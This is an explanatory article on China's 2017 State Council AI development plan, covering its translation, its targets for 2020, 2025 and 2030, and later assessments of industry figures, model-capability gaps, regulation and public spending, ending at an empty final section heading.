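# China's 2017 AI Development Plan: The English Translation and Later Assessments

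## The 2017 plan, its targets and its English translation

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划, often abbreviated AIDP) on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The plan sets goals for Chinese AI research, industry and regulation in three steps, with deadlines in 2020, 2025 and 2030. Analysts writing in English usually cite a translation that four specialists published at New America, a Washington think tank, on 1 August 2017.

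### What a State Council plan is

The State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017) begins with a covering notice. The State Council addressed it to provincial governments, ministries and other bodies directly under it, not to companies or universities, and told them to implement the plan conscientiously. The plan is therefore an instruction from the top of the executive to the offices below it. It creates no offences or fines, and China's legislature, the National People's Congress, never voted on it.

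A law that the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026 helps show where the 2017 plan ranks among China's plans. Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, prints the final text beside its three drafts. Article 2 confines the law to the five-year plan for the whole economy and society. According to China Daily's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the Communist Party's Central Committee makes recommendations for that plan, the State Council drafts it, and the Congress reviews and approves it. Article 24 ranks plans for single fields below the five-year plan and requires them to agree with it. The 2017 plan would belong to this lower group. The law was adopted almost nine years after the 2017 plan and did not govern it, but the legislators meant largely to codify existing practice.

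A plan does not appropriate money either. Under Article 27, central funds go first to the major tasks of the five-year plan, but officials must manage and spend them under the budget laws. The five-year plan is the highest in the system, so a plan for one technology can hardly have more power over spending. A ministry that wants to act on such a plan still has to get the money into a budget.

The targets in such plans are not always binding. In *The Chinese Science and Technology Planning Sub-System*, Xiao, Xu and Naughton (2022) studied the general science and technology plan for 2016–2020, which the State Council also issued and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) drafted. They counted 31 provincial and 39 ministerial plans below it, with city plans below those. Lower plans are formally supposed to follow higher ones, but provinces chose most of their own targets, and all the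 provincial targets the researchers examined were "indicative", meaning that nobody had to meet them. Jiangsu met 89 percent of its targets and Liaoning 7 percent. The study did not cover the AI plan, but MOST and the provinces had to carry it out through much the same system.

The 2017 plan is a *guihua* (规划, a coordinating plan). According to China Economic Review's *China's latest five year plan could be its last*, this word replaced the older *jihua* (计划, an imperative plan) in the title of the eleventh five-year plan. Planners then began to sort the main economic targets into binding ones, which count in officials' annual evaluations, and indicative ones. The 2017 plan's targets carry neither label. Heilmann and Melton, in *规划*, describe this kind of planning as a continuing cycle in which central and local officials negotiate, draft, try out, evaluate and adjust policy. They trace its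 effectiveness to the Party's system for evaluating officials. A plan without legal force can therefore still matter a good deal to a mayor who wants promotion.

Ministries soon wrote their own plans. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a three-year action plan in December 2017. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes it as one of several documents that add detail to the State Council's plan, with more immediate guidance and some concrete metrics. The Ministry of Education issued its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) in April 2018, citing by number the State Council notice it was meant to implement.

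### The three steps

The targets below follow DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) and were checked against the Chinese text. DigiChina, the project that published the translation, began at New America and is now at Stanford University.

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with advanced world levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
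| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws, ethical norms and policy system; capacity to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level overall; China the world's "primary" AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws, ethical norms and policy system |

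In the Chinese text, the plan's technology targets rise in fixed steps. China is to keep pace with the "advanced" level (先进) by 2020, be "leading" (领先) in some areas by 2025, and be leading overall by 2030. The plan gives no measure for any of these levels.

The plan sets numerical targets for industry size, but it does not define which firms or products make up the core AI industry or give a starting figure. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), which appeared the day after the plan's release, used a figure from the firm iiMedia Research of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017, which made the 2020 target a tenfold increase in three years. If the core industry only just met each minimum target, it would then grow more slowly, by about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 percent a year from 2025 to 2030.

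"Related industries" is even less precise. In the Chinese text, the target is the amount of business that AI drives in other sectors. DigiChina's translation of the 2020 target reverses this, so that related industries drive AI. The plan gives no way to determine how much of a car factory's output, for example, AI has driven, and two statisticians' estimates could differ by a factor of ten.

### Research directions and admitted weaknesses

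The targets take up little of the document. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) counted 530 English words under "Strategic Objectives" and 6,704 under "Focus Tasks", the long list of things that the State Council wanted people to invent, build or apply. Five research directions recur through it:

- Big data intelligence, which means getting from large data sets to knowledge and from knowledge to decisions. Unsupervised learning, where a system finds patterns without labelled examples, comes under this head.
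- Cross-media intelligence, or perception and reasoning that combine images, sound, speech and text.
- Swarm intelligence, which here is mostly about organising and rewarding the joint work of very many participants over the internet.
- Hybrid enhanced intelligence, in which a person stays in the loop or a brain and a machine work together.
- Autonomous intelligent systems, such as driverless cars, ships, drones and robots.

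The third of these, 群体智能, can mislead in English. The translators rendered it variously as "swarm", "mass", "collective" and "group" intelligence. "Swarm" suggests drones, but the drafters put drones under autonomous systems and used this heading for knowledge sharing and mass collaboration online.

Besides the five, the plan lists three longer-range fields: advanced machine learning, computing modelled on the brain, and quantum computing for AI. Natural language processing is the last of its eight "key general technologies". The plan does not use the term "large model" (大模型), now the usual Chinese name for the systems behind chatbots, although its drafters did ask for computing clusters that could support large-scale training.

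The applications range from smart fisheries to courts, and include video analysis and biometric identification for the police. The plan also has a separate part on military-civilian integration, under which AI would support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment.

The plan opens by stating that China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in speech and visual recognition. It then acknowledges that China still trailed developed countries. China lacked major original results and lagged in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment, high-end chips, materials, components and software. No Chinese institution or company had yet built a product ecosystem with international influence. The supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand", and infrastructure, regulations and technical standards all needed work. Several of the plan's tasks address these weaknesses.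 To increase the supply of talent, for example, the State Council asked universities to set up AI majors and institutes and admit more master's and doctoral students, and asked officials to use existing recruitment schemes to attract leading scientists from abroad.

### Who was to carry it out, and with what money

The plan assigned overall coordination to a leading small group for science and technology reform, a high-level, cross-ministry committee. MOST was to handle the daily work, including running the major research projects with other departments and housing a new AI Plan Implementation Office. A new AI Strategy Advisory Committee would study long-range questions and advise on major decisions.

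The plan organised its research projects as "1+N". The "1" was a new national megaproject on basic theory and shared technologies, and the "N" was AI work within existing programmes, including the chip and software megaprojects, the National Key Research and Development Plan and the National Natural Science Foundation.

The plan's section on resources gives no spending figure. It opens with the use of existing funds and facilities, calls for more fiscal support, and gives the market the dominant role in allocating resources, with state money as a guide. Private money was to come through angel investors, venture capital, the stock market and public-private partnerships. Elsewhere, the State Council offered AI companies existing tax breaks and deductions for research costs.

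The English translation is hard to follow on one funding channel. In DigiChina's version, officials use "existing policy input funds" and leading companies establish "marketized AI development bases". The Chinese terms are 政府投资基金 (government investment funds) and 发展基金 (development funds, not bases). The State Council was therefore referring to state-backed funds that buy stakes in companies, now usually called government guidance funds in English, and encouraging large firms to start their own investment funds. Readers who have only the translation could easily miss these funds, which are among the few concrete financing tools in the document.

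The State Council told officials to divide up the tasks, assign each to a responsible body with a schedule, and write annual and staged implementation plans. It also called for annual and mid-term evaluations and for adjusting the plan as the technology changed. It did not say who would evaluate, whether anyone would publish the results, or what would follow if China missed a target. The 2026 law is much stricter about the five-year plan, requiring the State Council to submit a mid-term evaluation to the legislature's standing committee and make it public in a suitable form.

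### The translation and its later homes

The four translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania. In their introduction, they called the plan "seminal" and "aspirational", invited corrections, and thanked John Costello, a New America fellow, for comments. They finished the translation twelve days after the release of the Chinese text.

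New America published their PDF in 2017 as *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. In October 2018 Webster changed "Next" to "New", which is the plain meaning of 新一代 and the form DigiChina used in its other work. He didn't change the rest of the text, so one heading still has "next-generation". The difference is small, but "next" suggests technology still to come, whereas the drafters wrote that AI had already entered its new stage.

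DigiChina developed around this and similar translations. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative gave it $250,000, explaining in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that international discussion of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum". In June 2019, New America (2019) announced that DigiChina would become a joint effort with Stanford. According to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021), new material has appeared on the Stanford site since March 2021, and the older translations followed that October.

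The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute also republished the text in 2021 in its *In Their Own Words* series, with thanks to DigiChina. The web page has "New Generation" in the title but "Next Generation" in the paragraph below, which the institute took from the 2017 introduction.

### "The world's primary AI innovation center"

The best-known phrase in the translation states the goal for 2030. The Chinese is 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, word for word "become world 主要 AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, so the translator has to add "the" or "a", and 主要 can mean "main", "primary" or "major".

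Translators and journalists worded this target differently. DigiChina's translation has "the world's primary AI innovation center". The other full translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), by Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo for the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, has "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world". Caixin Global wrote of "a major center", under a headline that put world leadership five years sooner. *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an article in the magazine 中国经贸聚焦, has "premier global AI innovation center".

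Both "primary" and "a major" are defensible translations, given how the document uses 主要 elsewhere. Near the beginning, the same pair of words, 世界主要, describes developed countries, and both full translations have "the world's major developed countries", a group with several members. But in the 2025 goals, AI is to become the 主要 force behind industrial upgrading, which both translate as "the main driving force", meaning a single one. The neighbouring phrases lean towards the stronger reading, "primary", since China is also to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology by 2030.

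The choice of wording matters most when judging in 2030 whether China met the plan's target. Under DigiChina's wording, China must become *the* primary centre, which means overtaking the United States, so it could build an enormous AI industry and still fail. If the target is to be *a* major centre, China could meet it without overtaking anyone, since several countries can be major centres at once. The Foundation's version also uses "the", so it is closer in meaning to DigiChina's than the word "major" suggests.

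The translation also affects what readers infer about Chinese intentions. "World-leading level" and "commanding heights" are ambitious phrases however one reads 主要, but the claim that Beijing had announced a bid for sole first place rests largely on the choice of article and adjective in English. DigiChina's version caught on. By February 2018 MacroPolo was quoting it as the plan's headline goal, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) called it "attention-grabbing".

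## Results measured against the 2020 and 2025 targets

The State Council ordered annual and mid-term evaluations of the 2017 plan, but it does not seem to have published one that compares results with the targets. Officials announce the size of the AI industry in speeches and at press conferences. Outsiders have to make their own comparisons for technology and law.

### The core AI industry

Two Chinese consultancies supply the early figures. iMedia Research's *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* puts the core industry at just over 51 billion yuan in 2019. *中国人工智能基础层行业发展研究报告* (2021), from its competitor iResearch, gives about twice as much for that year, 108.9 billion yuan, and 151.3 billion for 2020. Six months later, iResearch's *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022) raised both numbers slightly and estimated 199.8 billion for 2021.

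The later figures come from MIIT. Xiao Yaqing, then the minister, said in June 2022 that the core industry had passed 400 billion yuan (Global Times, *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan*, 2022). Eight months later, a ministry official put it at over 500 billion yuan (Global Times, *Nation's AI revenues reaching $71.8 billion last year*, 2023). In March 2026, the present minister, Li Lecheng, gave a figure of over 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025 (Caixin, *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan*, 2026).

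| Year | Core AI industry, billion yuan | Who gave the figure | The plan's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 51 | iiMedia Research | |
| 2019 | 109 to 116 | iResearch | |
| 2020 | 151 to 159 | iResearch | Over 150 |
| 2021 | 190 to 200 (estimates) | iResearch | |
| By June 2022 | Over 400 | MIIT | |
| By February 2023 | Over 500 | MIIT | |
| 2025 | Over 1,200 | MIIT | Over 400 |

By MIIT's count, China passed the 2025 target about three years early and the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan five years early. MIIT's figures show growth of roughly 34 percent a year from early 2023 to 2025, compared with the 22 percent that the targets implied. Measuring from iResearch's 2020 figure to MIIT's 2025 figure gives about 50 percent a year, but part of that growth comes from switching between two counts. The switch happens around 2021–22, when MIIT's total was about double iResearch's, a gap too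 large to be explained by six months of growth.

iResearch at least explains what it counts: computer vision, speech, conversational systems, machine learning (including self-driving), knowledge graphs, language processing and AI chips. When it measured computing hardware it took only the AI chip and left out the rest of the server. The MIIT officials gave no definition in the reported remarks, and a ministry that counted whole servers, or cars with driver assistance, would reach a much larger total. Local governments had generous counts of their own. Shanghai's five-year plan for the industry set a 2025 target of 400 billion yuan, as much as the State Council had asked of the entire country.

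The origin of the 1.2 trillion yuan figure is also unclear. China Daily's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reported it in December 2025 as a forecast by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT. In January, according to GMT8 Press (2026), vice-minister Zhang Yunming attributed the same number to "relevant institutions". By March the minister was stating it as a result. The count of companies had meanwhile risen from over 6,000 to over 6,200, but the yuan figure had not changed. Officials appear to have adopted a forecast, which may well have come from MIIT's own institute.

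Some consultancy figures cannot be used to check the plan's targets because they repeat them. iiMedia Research forecast a core industry of over 400 billion yuan in 2025 and over 1 trillion in 2030, the same figures as the State Council's. One chart in its *2020中国人工智能产业白皮书* is titled "scale and planning" (规模及规划), so the later bars are probably just the targets. Other estimates are credited to more than one organization. Global Times credits iResearch's forecast of about 600 billion yuan for 2026, with annual growth of 24.8 percent, to a different institute.

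The 2025 target of 400 billion yuan still appears to have been met. If MIIT still counts twice as much as iResearch would, the industry was worth about 600 billion yuan in 2025, well above the target. That is far below the 2030 target of 1 trillion, so the claim that China has already met that target depends entirely on MIIT's way of counting.

The 2020 result is a closer call. iResearch's first estimate was less than 1 percent above the target of 150 billion yuan, while by iiMedia's figures the industry would have had to triple in a single year to reach it. MIIT has said that the AI sector grew by 700 percent between 2019 and 2022. If it reached 500 billion yuan in 2022, it was worth about 63 billion in 2019, which is much nearer to iiMedia's figure than to iResearch's. The industry would have had to more than double in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, to meet the target.

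### Related industries

MIIT's announcements cover only the core industry, and there seems to be no official count of the business that AI drives in other sectors. iResearch made two estimates of it. Both give about 570 billion yuan for 2020, a little over half of the plan's 1 trillion target. For 2025, iResearch forecast between 1.66 and 1.74 trillion, about a third of the 5 trillion target. It made these forecasts before the chatbot boom, so the true figure for 2025 could be a good deal higher.

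iResearch defined the two counts differently. In July 2021 it included engineering services, data platforms, sales of computing and communications equipment, and the gains in output of companies that use AI. In January 2022 it described the same series as the software and hardware that customers buy alongside AI products. Yet its two totals for 2019 differ by no more than 0.1 billion yuan, which is hard to explain if the consultancy measured two different things.

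In the January report, iResearch also estimated that AI would bring 1.76 trillion yuan of benefit in 2021, more than double its own figure for related industries that year. It assumed that AI would reduce waste and add capacity worth 1.6 percent of China's 110 trillion yuan economy.

### Keeping pace by 2020

The first technology target was to be in step with the world's "advanced" level. In computer vision, Chinese companies had reached or passed that level. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk as dominating the global facial recognition market in the early 2020s. Many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States. Computer vision was also the largest part of the domestic AI industry, according to iResearch.

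Chinese developers were behind in large language models in 2020. OpenAI announced GPT-3 that May, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, including some for images and video. They compared the models' size, training computation, hardware and benchmark scores, and interviewed researchers at leading labs. The earliest of the 26, from December 2020, had 2.6 billion parameters. In April 2021, Huawei and its partners surpassed GPT-3 in size with PanGu-α, which had 207 billion parameters, but they stopped training it early, after about a fifth of GPT-3's computation. The server maker Inspur exceeded GPT-3's computation in October 2021, seventeen months after OpenAI's announcement.

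Ding and Xiao concluded that the top Chinese models were "not far behind" Western ones. The better-known estimate of the lag comes from Ding (2023), an interview with the magazine *Asterisk* titled *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. Ding said there that Chinese labs needed about one and a half to two years to produce models that performed as well as GPT-3. The two judgments are fairly consistent, because the report used parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance, and Chinese labs caught up in model size sooner than in capability.

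A model's reported size could also be badly misleading. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed lab, announced WuDao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion parameters, and English-language media called it the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao point out that WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models and that no paper clearly describes the one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

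Ding found nothing like InstructGPT in any of the 26 models, and he thought this was the more telling absence. InstructGPT was OpenAI's technique of using human feedback to make a model more useful and less toxic, and Ding saw it as the main step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. He acknowledged that he might have missed something, since the study ended in 2022. ChatGPT's release that November showed Chinese leaders that their country had fallen behind in this part of the field.

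Whether China met the 2020 target depends on how strictly one defines "advanced", the lowest of the plan's three levels. A country eighteen months behind the world's best laboratory and ahead of almost everyone else can reasonably claim to have reached that level.

### The gap since DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a start-up linked to a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, about four months earlier, in September 2024. Singer and Sheehan place R1 "squarely at the global frontier". Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 went further, calling the performance gap between the United States and China "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), R1 briefly matched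 the best American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 percent.

The gap looks wider when measured in months. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). These comparisons cover only released models, so they exclude any stronger models that labs have kept private.

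A gap between AI models is easier to interpret in months than as a percentage, because a percentage depends on where a benchmark's designers put zero. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged by eight points on its index, or four months on average. Eight points is only about 5 percent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is about 152.

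The gap also varies widely by task. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). A week later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported on a joint British and American study in which K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models. CAISI based its estimate of K3's cyber ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

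The gap between Chinese and US AI was shrinking for most of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Bloomberg Intelligence put the overall performance gap at 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (reported in ChinaTechNews.com 2026, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily 2026) put it at around 3 percent. At the end of November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs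 of a stronger one) among the causes.

The 2025 target was a world-leading level in only "some" technologies and applications, and China met this half of it. Open-weight models are the strongest example, and computer vision is a second. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in 2026. Chris McGuire gave a similar assessment of Kimi K3 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These rankings date from just after the deadline, but Qwen's following took years to build.

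"Major breakthroughs" in basic theory are harder to find. Caixin's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) credits China with 41 percent of top papers. That share measures volume and quality, but a breakthrough also has to be something other laboratories build on. DeepSeek's training methods arguably qualify. The larger shifts in the field during the plan's first eight years, GPT-3, ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, all came from the United States.

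High-end chips, which the State Council listed among China's weaknesses in 2017, remain the clearest shortfall, though the gap is hard to express in months. In 2021 iResearch wrote that Nvidia and other early entrants had almost monopolised the market for chips that train models in data centres. Only three of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's study were explicitly trained without Nvidia's processors, and the supercomputer used for one of them, BaGuaLu, ran on a dated 14-nanometre chip design. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Singer and Sheehan judge the early effect modest, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. By mid-2025, however, a shortage of high-end chips threatened to delay DeepSeek's next model.

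### Whether the plan named the right research

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in June 2017, a month before the State Council released the plan. The plan's drafters could hardly have known what the transformer would lead to. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese leaders then thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not see the potential of generative models.

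Some of the plan's headings cover later developments in AI. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, which fits the plan's call for unsupervised learning under "big data intelligence". Models that handle text, images and sound together, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Zidong Taichu of 2021, are close to its "cross-media intelligence". But headings that broad would have covered almost any success. The plan did not single out scaling up one general model, the approach that led to GPT-3 and later to DeepSeek.

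Chinese market analysts were also slow to see the commercial potential of large models. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, iResearch doubted that large models would be profitable, arguing that training cost too much and that small models already met most customers' needs.

The plan did better on applications. Kyle Chan, testifying to a US House committee in April 2026, described it as an effort to work AI into manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors, not to build artificial general intelligence. On that reading, vision, speech and robotics are a fairer test of the plan than the language models that now dominate comparisons with the United States.

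### Ethics, rules and the missing law

The first ethical norms, due by 2020, appeared on time. In June 2019 an expert committee set up by MOST issued eight principles for "responsible AI", including fairness, respect for privacy, and safety and controllability. In September 2021 the same committee issued more detailed ethical norms for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI, but neither document carries penalties.

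Binding rules were later than the plan had asked. Singer and Sheehan characterise the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a time of minimal regulation, with only preliminary responses to deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. The agency that then took over rule-making, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had played only a marginal part in the plan's early years. Its main concern was control of information, and its rules came quickly:

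- From March 2022, companies had to give users some control over recommendation algorithms. A filing portal opened that August, which MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by a German research institute, identifies as the origin of the later licensing system for language models.
- From January 2023, providers had to label deepfakes and other synthetic media and register users under their real names.
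- In July 2023 the regulator and six other bodies issued interim measures for generative AI.
- From September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata.

Some provisions were too vague to enforce, such as the duty of recommendation services to "actively transmit positive energy". The regulator also gave way on its generative AI measures. Its April 2023 draft required training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, a standard no developer could meet. The regulator softened the final version after scholars published objections and companies including Baidu lobbied.

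The plan also called for China to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025. The Chinese word 安全 means both "security" and "safety", so the goal covers political content as well as accidents. The state has built a working system for controlling content. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the regulator in 2024, up from 64 the year before, and its inspectors test how reliably a model gives acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Work on more severe dangers, such as people losing control of an AI system, began much later. Singer and Sheehan date the first safety commitments by sixteen Chinese companies, and the founding of a Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, to around the time DeepSeek released R1. A strict reader could say that China met the goal for censorship but had only started work on other risks.

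The 2025 target also mentions laws, but the National People's Congress has passed little on AI, and the rules above come from ministries and agencies. Officials had discussed a comprehensive AI law, but after ChatGPT's release they cared more about catching up than about control. They put the law off, chose to amend existing rules step by step, and missed the 2025 deadline. In October 2025, the legislature added a single article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, provides for state support for AI research and computing power, better ethical norms, and closer monitoring of risks.

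## Spending records and local action after the plan

Reaching a target does not show that the 2017 plan helped, since Chinese companies might have built the same industry without it. Better evidence would be a change in how officials, companies and investors used their money after July 2017. The plan doesn't include a spending figure, so the search for that evidence has to start with other budgets.

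### Public research money

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and that the figure would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson gave no method and did not claim that the money was public or that it went to research, but commentators compared these figures with the Pentagon's research budget. Acharya and Arnold (2019) sought a more reliable estimate in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

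China's published budget has no line for AI. Acharya and Arnold therefore took the Ministry of Finance's science totals for 2018 and estimated what share of each went to AI:

- Basic research received 64.9 billion yuan. A keyword search of grants from the National Natural Science Foundation put AI's share at 3.1 percent. The foundation's own accounts gave 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. The result was at most about 2 billion yuan.
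- Applied research and development received 371.8 billion yuan. Here they read funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, with 594 sub-projects. Only 22 passed a strict test for AI, while 85 passed a loose one that let in robotics and "smart" systems. They settled on a share of 3 to 10 percent, or 11 to 37 billion yuan.
- Defence was mostly guesswork. The ministry had left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. They supposed that up to all of it was military, that 60 percent of that was research, and that 1 to 10 percent of the research concerned AI. This gave 1.8 to 19 billion yuan.

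The estimated total was between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion, a range meant to show only the order of magnitude. Confidence was low to moderate that China was spending "a few billion dollars" a year, and moderate to high that it was not spending tens of billions. The second judgment is easier to defend, because all the research spending itemised by the ministry came to about $63 billion, and $20 billion for AI would have been nearly a third of that. The estimate also put China roughly level with the United States, which planned to spend about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020.

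The estimate covers only one year, so without a comparable figure for 2016, nobody can tell whether spending jumped after the plan. According to the notes to CSET's Chinese edition, the science foundation's AI grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018, but that period began three years before the plan. Public spending has probably grown a good deal since. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, a 2025 report by the security company Recorded Future, judged that Chinese government funding for AI likely exceeded that of the US federal and state governments.

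Some research funding can be traced directly to the plan. In October 2018, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued its first call under the plan's AI megaproject, offering 870 million yuan for up to 39 projects. The guide to the 2020 call, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, opens by citing the plan. That year the ministry offered 560 million yuan in central government funding, about $81 million, for 22 research tasks. The five tasks in basic theory required no matching funds. For the sixteen tasks on shared technologies and applications, applicants had to raise at least two yuan from other sources for each yuan of central funding, and for the one chip task, at least one yuan.

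The tasks ranged from marking school exams to scheduling factory work. One theory task was to develop general language models, in the same year that GPT-3 was released. But the 560 million yuan was spread over 22 tasks, which left only about 25 million each for projects lasting three to five years. The larger 2018 call equals about 6 percent of CSET's lowest estimate of public spending on AI research that year, so most of the money must have come through other programmes, many of them older than the plan.

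### Call and response

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the plan worked mainly through local officials, so central research grants may be the wrong place to look for its effects. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he calls this kind of document a "call-and-response" policy.

The State Council declares a technology important and publishes a list of hundreds of things it would like to see. A mayor or university president then looks through the list for something that would work locally. The criteria for promoting officials are secret, but a project in a field the State Council has just endorsed is a good way to stand out. The mayor can offer subsidies, buy a product or host a demonstration, and companies and investors move in because they expect customers and profits. Many of the projects fail. In 2018 MacroPolo expected tens of billions of dollars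 in waste and corruption, and thought that China's leaders had accepted this in exchange for a much larger economic gain.

Sheehan's examples for MacroPolo date from February 2018, seven months after the plan's release:

- Officials in Xiong'an, a new city, worked with Baidu to demonstrate self-driving vehicles.
- Police in Changping, a district of Beijing, spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras.
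- A mid-tier engineering university in Shandong opened the province's first AI research centre, for medical and marine uses.
- A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that set up there.

The Nanjing fund was fourteen times the size of MOST's 2020 call, but its 8 billion yuan was only the announced amount. Acharya and Arnold found that Chinese government guidance funds had raised no more than a third of their announced capital by late 2018, and that most planned to spend it over as long as ten years. At those rates, the Nanjing zone would have invested less than 300 million yuan a year. Nationwide, they identified 48 funds with some interest in AI and a combined target of $628 billion. After allowing for money not yet raised or spent and investments in other technologies, they estimated that the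 funds invested $2 billion to $8 billion in AI companies in 2018, and suspected that even this was too high.

In the four cases, officials did what Sheehan's account predicts, but the cases can't show what those officials would have done without the plan. A Beijing police force might well have bought tracking software anyway. The account also doesn't cover everything in the plan. MacroPolo described the push for Chinese AI chips and the military projects as far more top-down.

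Sheehan believes the plan had "a real material impact", bringing a surge of start-ups and a major increase in academic research. He draws on these cases, and he also watched the response closely and talked with entrepreneurs, investors and students at the time. He concedes that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from an industry's existing momentum, and that officials sometimes take credit for what was happening anyway.

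### Companies older than the plan

Paul Triolo, one of the plan's translators, gave that momentum much more weight. Triolo and Goodrich (February 2018) wrote that the government was "riding a wave" of private development, and asked whether the plan would peter out like earlier campaigns for the internet of things and big data. A year later, in *China’s AI trajectory is set by entrepreneurs and international collaboration*, Triolo and Scott argued that companies led and the government followed, and that the best companies would have kept growing without its support. SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Malong all date from 2014 or earlier, and had won competitions and filed patents well before the plan. Many leading start-ups grew out of the Chinese research labs of foreign multinationals, or out of universities such as Tsinghua. Their engineers read and published in English and belonged to an international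 research community.

The founding dates show that the plan did not create these companies. They are much weaker evidence about growth, because a company founded in 2014 can still grow faster when a city becomes its customer in 2018. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) put Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year and cite earlier research in which purchases of facial recognition stimulated innovation. Triolo and Scott, however, argue that security was only one market and that Malong did well in retail. Police forces and guidance funds were already spending before July 2017, so state support could have mattered a great deal even if the plan itself mattered little.

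### The investment boom and its timing

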